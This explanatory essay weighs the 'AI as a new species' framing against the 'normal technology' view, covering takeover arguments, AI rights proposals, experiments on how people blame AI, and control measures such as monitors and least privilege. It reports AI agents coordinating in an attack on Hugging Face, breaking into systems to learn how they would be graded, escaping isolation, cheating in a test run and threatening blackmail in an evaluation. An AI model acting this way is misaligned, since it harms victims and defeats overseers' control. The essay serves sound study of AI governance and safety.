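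One of the paper's examples is the formula that the UK government used to grade school-leavers in 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools. But the formula did not choose steps towards a goal as an AI agent does, and the government abandoned it within days of publishing the grades, so people could bypass it after all. The paper's test picks out systems with power over people, whether or not those systems are agents. Such power is a good reason for audits, rights of appeal and the checks and balances that the paper borrows from constitutional law, but it does not show that the systems are a new kind of being.

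### The gorilla argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people's possible future with AI to the situation of gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line and whose future now depends on what people allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. By the early 1980s, the number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of Rwanda, Uganda and Congo had fallen to about 250. Across their whole range they now number more than 1,000, largely because people decided to protect them. Gorillas had no say in either the decline or the recovery, which supports Russell's point.

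The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument a fuller form in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), where he called it the second-species argument. It makes four claims:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. Building them will therefore lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

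People would then be in the gorillas' position. The first claim is a forecast, and experts' estimates of when it might come true differ by decades. The 2026 incidents only weakly support the second and third claims, because the agents used forbidden means to reach goals that people had set, which is a much smaller conflict than wanting a different future.

The fourth claim relies on the comparison with gorillas, which assumes that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence. The evidence for that is mixed. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. People also had brains as large as ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or built a city.

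The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because they accumulate knowledge over generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not prepare it safely. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha but lacked their accumulated knowledge.

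This weakens the inference that a more intelligent system would end up in control. A brilliant system with no money, allies or access to machinery might be as helpless as the explorers. The point is less reassuring for language models, which start with much of what people have written down and whose copies can share what they discover. Ngo expected copying and learning from one another to be part of AI's advantage. The gorilla comparison also leaves out that developers can inspect and retrain AI models, which gorillas could not do with the first humans.

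### Would AI systems act as one group?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that copies of an AI can cooperate even to their own detriment. Suleyman (2026) reports in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. Coordinating agents looked for others that were running out of computing budget and sent them to do experiments that would help the rest. They told one agent to proceed only if it accepted what they called "permadeath".

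But these agents worked for one company on one set of tests, and most were looking for the same information. Even so, some refused to join. Agents negotiating for rival firms would have opposing goals, and a fraud-detection system has a reason to stop another company's agent. People might therefore have AI systems on their side from the start, provided those systems do what their owners ask.

Many AI systems serving competing owners could leave people with less and less influence without uniting or planning to do so, much as people came to dominate gorillas without ever agreeing to. Farmers cleared forest for fields, hunters sold meat, and armies fought in gorilla habitat, each for their own reasons. Restricting messages between agents would help against a united group of AI systems, but not if rival companies hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors have done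 so.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for a similar chain of six steps: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplied together, they give about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Someone can therefore think most of the steps are likely and the conclusion unlikely. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the total too low if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Even 5% would be far more risk than regulators accept from a reactor or an airliner.

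### Which precedents come with the species description?

Calling AI a species draws attention to encounters between groups with separate interests and away from ordinary product safety tools. In the table, each precedent is assessed by the feature that produced its lesson.

| Precedent | Lesson | What the lesson depends on | Does it hold for AI agents in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between unequal societies | A small, better-equipped group can take over a large society | Newcomers with their own aims, whom nobody can switch off | Mostly not |
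| Domestication | People can breed animals to be safe company | People choose which animals reproduce | Partly, since developers choose which models to keep |
| Diplomacy | Rivals can agree on limits | Each side can make promises and keep them | Not yet |
| Granting legal status | A new legal person can own, owe and be sued | Assets, and people who answer for it | Only if the law supplies both |
| Technical standards | Makers can meet a common test | Makers control the design | Yes, though tests predict conduct less well |
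| Recalls | A maker can remove a dangerous product | Someone can find and withdraw each copy | Yes on a developer's servers, no for published models |
| Insurance | Premiums reward care and pay victims | Insurers can estimate losses | Partly, since records are short |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, argued in 2020 that conquests like Hernán Cortés's show how a modest advantage could be enough for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But he also had tens of thousands of local allies, chiefly the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. The Tlaxcalans' role is the better lesson for AI, because companies and governments that hurry to deploy powerful systems against their rivals could give those systems access they would never gain alone.

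Domestication suggests a happier outcome. From 1959 Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes in Siberia by selecting those least afraid of people, and within about six generations some pups sought human company. AI developers also select for friendly behaviour, but some models may recognise when they are being tested and behave well only during the test, which the foxes could not do.

Diplomacy fits today's systems worst. *Claude's Constitution* reads a little like a treaty because Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning, ask for Claude's feedback on major decisions and allow more autonomy as trust grows. But nobody can enforce those promises, and Anthropic can retrain Claude.

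The species description is therefore most misleading in leaving out precedents such as recalls and certification. A developer can still recall a model that runs on its own servers or certify it against a standard, though nobody does either with a species. Lawmakers who took the description literally might neglect these measures while they still work. The description would become more accurate if AI systems could keep themselves running without their makers.

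### Is AI more like a library than a mind?

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models are cultural and social technologies rather than new minds. Such technologies, which include writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, let people use what other people have learned. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model condenses an enormous amount of text and also loses detail. On this view, asking whether a model is smarter than a person makes no more sense than asking whether a library is.

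Earlier technologies and institutions offer useful precedents for AI. Print led to publishers and editors who could be held responsible for errors, and to disputes over who should be paid for copying. Markets led to disclosure rules, and bureaucracies led to rights of appeal. Many of AI's harms, such as confident errors, failure to credit writers and a narrowing of what people read, are closer to these precedents than to an encounter with another species.

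The comparison of AI to libraries, markets and bureaucracies is less convincing for agents. An AI agent can break into another system to find out how it will be graded, which a library cannot do. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that markets and bureaucracies also act in ways nobody chose, as in the Flash Crash. But many people's trades combined to produce that crash, whereas an AI agent can carry out a whole intrusion itself. A model can be a summary of human culture and still choose its own steps once a developer connects it to tools. The Yandruwandha example suggests that a model's store of culture may help explain its ability to act, since stored culture is much of what makes people capable.

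Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people often treat analogies with aliens, chimpanzees or viruses as evidence, although these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave. In response to the warning that raising an AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee that may one day attack its owner, he asked why the comparison should not be with a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the choice between them decides the conclusion in advance. He expects AI systems to develop within human society, trained on human writing and selected by customers who want something they can trust.

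Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is possible, but denies that it shows misalignment is likely. The same limit should apply to the gorilla argument. One critic replied that Barnett's own picture, which Barnett called a straightforward extrapolation, also relies on informal comparison, since nobody has a worked-out theory of how future systems will behave. Both criticisms are reasons to look at evidence about actual systems. Customers' choices have probably made chatbots more pleasant, as Barnett expected, but they did not prevent the 2026 break-ins, which happened in tests that no customer saw. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as normal technology, also reject the species picture.

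### Does it matter whether AI is conscious?

Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic shows how easy it is to confuse the question of how to control AI systems with the question of whether people owe them anything. Owning property doesn't depend on being conscious, since companies own property and chimpanzees, which are almost certainly conscious, do not. The harm an AI agent can do doesn't depend on consciousness either. An unconscious agent can break into a hospital's computers, and a conscious one with no permissions might harm nobody.

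Suleyman argues that Anthropic's reasoning is circular because the company trains Claude on a document that treats its consciousness as an open question, and Claude then expresses uncertainty about its consciousness. This is a strong objection to using Claude's words as evidence about its consciousness. The objection also applies to the AI agents that have been emailing sympathetic philosophers to discuss their own consciousness, as reported in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026). It does not show that Claude is unconscious, because that would require a theory of consciousness that scientists agree on.

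He also claims that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control, and asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face agents with such beliefs. Investigators traced that attack to a mistaken belief about a scorer, so it is weak evidence about what a belief in rights would do. By contrast, Anthropic expects a model with a stable identity to behave more predictably. Researchers could compare the two predictions by training otherwise similar models with and without such language, then measuring how often each resists correction. Both companies also have commercial interests in the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) points out that Microsoft competes with Anthropic while paying it large sums for its models.

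The two companies disagree less about control than this suggests. The constitution asks Claude never to clearly undermine Anthropic's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct it, and does not make this depend on Claude's moral status. Suleyman has said that he would change his mind if new evidence emerged. According to *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he would then call for developers to stop until they could design consciousness out. If a model could suffer, the danger that made a shutdown necessary would be the same, but shutting the model down or retraining it might harm it, and people would have to weigh that harm against safety.

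### Would rights for AI make people safer?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, defend some legal rights for AI on grounds that don't depend on AI being conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers a future AI system whose own goals conflict with human goals. People would have reason to shut it down or retrain it, and it would have reason to strike first. The payoffs below are invented to show the problem, with the people's payoff first in each pair.

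| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack AI** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1, although both would get 3 from peace. A promise not to attack would not help, because either side would gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they can trade with humans. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 6 and a surprise attack only 5. Mutual attack also remains stable, so each side needs some reason to expect peace from the other.

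An older example of this approach dates from 1303, when Edward I of England granted foreign merchants protection, freedom to trade and quick justice in return for higher customs duties. The merchants received no share in government, and the king collected revenue that he would have lost by seizing their goods.

The proposal's main weakness is that property also makes its owner more powerful. If owning data centres raised the AI's payoff for a surprise attack from 5 to 7, keeping the peace would no longer be worthwhile for the AI, even with trade. Suleyman has a similar worry about AI with its own resources. Trade also protects people only while they have something the AI system needs. The argument does not yet apply to today's agents, which have shown little sign of lasting goals that property could serve.

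Some US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, partly in reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

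The ban on managing companies may matter more than the declaration about sentience. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could already set up a US limited liability company, make a program's decisions binding in its agreement, and then leave it with no human members. The company would be the legal person, so a law that denies personhood to AI might not affect it. Bans on personhood do stop a developer from blaming software that has no money to pay, but the tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected that excuse without such a law.

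Some scholars want categories between thing and person. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes scoring each system on its computing, physical, social and thinking abilities, and reassessing it after major updates. "Confined actors", such as factory robots, would face stricter product liability. "Socially-aware interactors", such as companion robots, would bring duties of care and have limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation. Systems deeply integrated on all four measures, which may not exist yet, could receive a qualified legal personhood like a company's.

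The scheme's middle class addresses a real problem, since an elderly person may suffer when a company switches off a robot they have grown attached to. But the law could protect that person by requiring the company to give notice, without giving the robot a right to stay switched on. Such a right could also delay a shutdown in an emergency. The scheme gives most weight to social ties, which are a poor guide to danger. The Hugging Face agents had no bodies and almost no relationships with people, so they would probably count as confined actors, like factory robots.

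## Does calling AI an agent change whom people blame and which policies they want?

Margaryan, and Timaite and Castelle, worry that the word "agent" moves blame from companies to machines, and Maas's review holds that the words people use for AI affect policy at every stage. Psychologists can test for a shift in blame by describing the same event in different words, which they call framing, or by changing the event so that the AI makes a choice it did not make before. People who assign blame according to what the AI did are responding to the facts, as courts want them to, but if framing alone moved blame, a company could influence a jury with a well-written press release.

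### The same event in different words

There is good reason to expect framing to affect whom people blame. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of a tablecloth fire. In one, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" as she reached for a napkin, and in the other "the candle toppled". Readers of the first account blamed her more and thought she should pay more, and another team later found the same result.

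Petersen and Almor (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They had 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional system whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company that made the system. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

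On average, the wording made almost no difference. The AI scored 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, and the company scored 72 and 69. But the students' ratings varied so widely that the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the AI's one-point difference is about 12 points either way. The researchers would have needed about 1,500 people to detect a five-point difference reliably.

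Petersen and Almor then used a statistical model that let the effect of the wording vary with how much experience with AI each student reported. In this model, the agent wording raised the AI's rating among students with little experience (p = 0.032) and lowered the company's rating (p = 0.036). The lower company rating would worry Timaite and Castelle, but in the raw averages the company scored slightly higher with the agent wording. In a model of this type, the figure for wording alone usually describes a student at the bottom of the experience scale, not a typical student, so the model and the raw averages can both be correct. Together they are weak evidence that the word "agent" protects companies in general. The students' experience mattered much more than the wording. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI an average of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34.

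*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with longer texts. Americans without a background in computer science read seven or eight pages about large language models or about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. Each text came in two versions with the same content. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including a set in which they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. The final sample of 815 people included a smaller group that read something else.

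Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means that the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one. By convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the factor in favour of no effect was 7.3 for the AI's responsibility rank, 6.4 for the developer's, and 7.1 for fear of losing control over AI. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

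The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which are behind most AI agents. For these models, the Bayes factors were 2.8 for the AI's rank and 1.9 for loss of control, too small to settle the question. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, and both factors fell further when Hou and colleagues allowed for smaller effects. Wording could therefore still have a small effect on blame.

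A separate group of 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). The other four groups had moved slightly the other way on both questions, so answering the survey twice is unlikely to explain the change. One sitting therefore seems long enough to change some opinions if the text gives people new information. But the articles did not change how participants ranked users and developers, and the results for the AI's rank and for loss of control were inconclusive.

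Nouns may affect blame more than verbs do. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) described accidents in 24 settings, calling the device either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" and keeping the rest of the text identical. In one accident, a metal rod the device was moving impaled a car worker's shoulder. In two studies, with 145 and 143 people, participants blamed the robot about 0.3 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale. They also thought the robot had more self-control and more influence over events, but not more capacity to feel.

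*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found a similar pattern with a car's warning system. On a 200-point scale, 746 participants rated an AI warning system 47 points more responsible for a crash when it was on than when it was off, and the driver 28 points less responsible. Another 194 people read the crash stories without any mention of AI, and they rated the system's responsibility about the same whether it was on or off, with no reliable difference. Participants in both studies strongly agreed that the warning system was a tool. People can therefore call an AI system a tool and still hold it partly responsible, so the choice between "agent" and "tool" seems to matter less than critics of either word suppose.

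The words "autonomous" and "AI" suggest that a device can assess a situation and might have responded differently, so it may be reasonable to blame an autonomous robot more than a machine. But someone who blames Dr. A.I. more when told it "recommended" a cure than when told it "generated" a recommendation has learned nothing new about the event.

### What if the AI chose the harmful act?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided on its own. In their story, an AI assistant hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user tells it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user asks only for money quickly, and the AI decides to hack. In a third, the user only mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for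 itself to seek money and influence. A later study added a developer that had either ignored a worrying test result or skipped proper testing. About 160 British and American participants in each study rated how far each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
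| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored a test result | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer skipped proper testing | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Once the AI chose the method, participants saw it as the main cause. Whether it had also chosen the goal made no measurable difference, although an AI that seeks power for itself would alarm most safety researchers far more than one that takes a criminal shortcut. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people trace events back past anyone or anything that only carries out someone else's wishes, until they reach a person or AI that could have acted otherwise.

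The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the AI's choice. The user is a thief only in the version where he orders the hacking, and only that version calls him "a malicious user". The version where the AI chooses to hack says that it "took the initiative". But when the AI made the choice, its rating rose by 18 points and the user's fell by 31. These changes are much larger than those Petersen and Almor found when they changed only the wording, so most of the difference probably comes from what the AI and the user did.

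Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles to see whether people judge a person and a machine alike. The AI told Brown to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown 93 as a cause and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI when it had made that decision. They rated the AI 27 as a cause for telling Brown to make money, compared with 51 for Brown when he had given the AI the same instruction. When one explicitly told the other to hack the bank, participants rated Brown as the greater cause in either role.

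Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, did not find this double standard. In two of their three studies, which together involved 628 people, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was a person or a machine. The findings may differ because Meier and colleagues described people and machines acting independently in areas such as driving, medicine and war, whereas in Carro and Lagnado's story one party instructs the other. That could matter because few people would think a chatbot's request for money excuses a man who robs a bank.

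### Does blaming the AI let people off?

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could have given everyone 100, but blame for one party often reduced blame for another. Meier and colleagues found this in their third study whether the other party was a person or a machine, and Longin and colleagues found it for drivers. In Dawtry and Callan's research, however, participants blamed the manager responsible for workplace safety equally whether a "robot" or a "machine" had caused the injury.

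In Carro and Lagnado's studies, the user's rating fell the most when the story included other parties. When the AI had chosen to hack, adding a careless developer lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 but did not reliably change the AI's. The user's rating fell even though the new version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. Another study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a program that carried it out. The model was rated 69 and the program 78, while the user's rating fell to 25. The researchers compared separate groups of people, and those in the later studies were on average about eight years older, so some of the difference may come from who took part. If the effect is real, a technical witness who explains an AI agent's components in detail could make its user look less responsible without saying anything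 about the user.

Participants blamed the developer as well as the AI. When the AI had chosen to hack, the developer's blame score was 82, at least as high as the AI's. In Petersen and Almor's study, the company scored well above the AI with either wording. In Hou and colleagues' everyday scenarios, participants on average blamed the AI less than the user or the developer. Developers therefore have little reason to expect the public to excuse them because their agent made the decision.

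Both developers in Carro and Lagnado's stories had done something wrong. No version described a developer that tested its system thoroughly but whose agent still robbed a bank, so the study cannot separate blame for making the AI from blame for carelessness. That case is also the hardest for product law. Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the "responsibility gap", the idea that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous systems may no longer be responsible for what the systems do. The results are good evidence about whom people blame, but philosophers who worry about the gap are asking whether anyone deserves the blame, which a survey cannot answer.

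Participants also blamed the developer who had skipped proper testing about as much as the one who had seen the test result (82 against 78), even though they thought the developer who skipped testing was less able to foresee the harm (62 against 81). A law that punished developers only for risks they knew about would favour companies that avoided finding out. A "reason to know" standard, like the one in Hawley and Murphy's bill, is closer to how these participants judged.

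### Which policies do people want?

Few experiments measure support for particular AI policies. Hou and colleagues came closest when they asked people how far testing can prevent harm. Their articles about danger lowered confidence in testing, but a reader with less confidence might want stricter tests, a ban, or no tests at all. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI, and Hou and colleagues cite their study as a reason to use texts about risk. But a text that stresses risks changes the arguments readers see as well as the wording. No experiment seems to have described the same AI system as an agent to some people and a tool to others, and then asked whether they favoured licensing, liability or a ban.

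In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in a fictional city as either a beast or a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely to want tougher policing, while those who read the virus version were more likely to want social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. These conflicting results are a reason not to assume, without testing, that wording strongly affects opinions about AI.

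Surveys give correlational evidence. Over a year, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for metaphors for AI and sorted more than 12,000 responses into 20 main types. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. But the metaphor need not have caused the distrust, since someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason. Trust in a product also differs from a view about its regulation, because a person can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to license its maker.

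The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked about policy in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences. Some 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69% supported a ban on creating it, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Belief in AI minds and opposition to building them had both risen since 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and could have caused both changes, so the results do not show that people want bans because they see AI as a mind. Many people who supported rights for sentient AI probably also wanted to ban its creation, which suggests that seeing AI as sentient can go along with support for quite different policies.

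### Juries, voters and legislators

Short fictional stories are useful for studying jurors because legal judgments about causes often rest on common sense. But real jurors hear days of evidence, arguments from both sides' lawyers and instructions on the law, and then argue with one another. Carro and Lagnado's story states that the AI decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. In a real trial the company might dispute that, as the two sides in *Benavides v. Tesla* disagreed about the car's automatic braking.

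A jury also cannot order the AI to pay. In *Benavides*, the jurors had to divide the fault between the driver and Tesla. Carro and Lagnado's participants could give the AI 73, the developer 82 and the user 38, so we can't tell from their answers where the AI's share would go if only people and companies could pay. Jurors who saw the AI as the developer's creation might add its share to the developer's. Jurors who saw it as an outside cause might award the victim less. Researchers could test this by letting some mock jurors assign fault to the AI and others only to the people and companies involved.

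The evidence about voters is limited in other ways. Hou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and as a group they were fairly young and leaned towards the Democrats. They took part between January and May 2026, before agents broke into Hugging Face. People who have read about that attack may picture an AI agent quite differently from people who have only used a chatbot. A single-session experiment also cannot measure the effect of hearing companies, journalists and politicians use the word "agent" for years.

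None of these teams studied legislators, who get much of their information from staff, lobbyists and expert witnesses. A statute's wording can also affect a case without changing anyone's opinion about blame, as "whoever" did in Perplexity's appeal. A law can use the word "agent" without shifting liability to the AI, as Hawley and Murphy's bill shows.

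## Can ordinary technology rules govern AI agents?

People who describe AI as an ordinary technology see no need for a new legal category for AI agents. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

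The word "normal" has caused some confusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee AI systems that think much as people do, which sounds more like science fiction than like electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They claim that the history of earlier technologies is the best guide to AI unless specific evidence suggests otherwise.

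### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and people adopting those products. A model can improve overnight, but a firm then has to rearrange its work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

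Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable on minor ones.

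Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as a more intelligent species because they think that power matters more than intelligence and that people owe their power to knowledge and tools, including AI. They accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely. They would rather prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than rely on training to make powerful systems behave safely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't want a person to approve every step, because either the reviewer starts approving everything without scrutiny or the company loses business to rivals that skip the review. They prefer methods that other engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can watch it at work. A circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires.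 In their 2025 guide, they wrote that keeping control of AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they coauthored with others, deals more directly with AI agents. It borrows four questions from fields such as aviation: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The paper warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable.

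Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails at the same two tasks in ten, so its employer can give those to a person. The other fails at random, so its chance of doing a given task correctly five times in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both have the same accuracy score. Severe failures are even harder to measure. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. If an AI developer ran a million test tasks without a disaster, it would know only that the rate was probably below three per million tasks.

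Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues applied similar scepticism to Google's claim in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google published neither the code nor the logs. They still count the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, and Google had to add measures to prevent it.

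### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing models. They explain why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Nuclear controls worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly published models trail the best ones by only a few months.

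Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been free for years. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to the systems at risk and made the programs a standard part of testing. They want the same kind of help for hospitals, schools and power grids, which often cannot defend themselves well. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of patient, cooperative work, and that restricting a few companies looks tempting by comparison.

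### Does existing law already reach the companies?

A reviewer for Jotwell describes the legal version of this view as "We can control it through normal order". Under ordinary law, a court can ask what the company did without deciding what an AI agent is.

Negligence law can already hold a company liable for following its industry's poor practices. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radio receivers would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but few tug owners supplied them. In 1932 a US appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Likewise, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals also left their agents unmonitored. The claimant still has to name the missing precaution, which was easy in the tug case but is harder when an agent exploits a flaw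 that nobody knew about.

US consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency has sued companies that were themselves victims of crime. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the criminals were to blame, but in 2015 an appeals court let the FTC treat the company's weak security as unfair to its customers, without having to show that anyone at Wyndham wanted the theft.

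The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed this on 30 September. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reports that technology leaders had signed an accord to regulate themselves the day before. Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

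The FTC's powers have gaps. To call a practice unfair, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, but the main victims of the 2026 break-ins were companies and governments. It may find it easier to show that a developer misled customers about how safe its agents were. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security because it was too vague to enforce. An order telling a developer to keep its agents under reasonable control might fail for the same reason.

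The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, The News International reports. That would cover Anthropic's three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. It would not obviously cover the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had asked the model only to look up spending on medicines.

Existing law is also slow. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the 2019 crash, and Tesla was still appealing in November 2026. The best-known language model in 2019 was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Courts can still compensate victims after such a delay, and the prospect of a large verdict makes companies more careful, but by the time a court rules on an AI agent, companies will have released several newer generations.

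### Where do critics think the ordinary approach fails?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two of these are that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the project's best-known scenario, puts great weight on the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

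This reply is convincing for a hospital that takes years to approve a new tool. It is less convincing for computer security, where the barrier is also outside the agent but technical skill can defeat it. OpenAI's agents got past their isolation in July by finding flaws in it, and a more skilled agent would probably find more.

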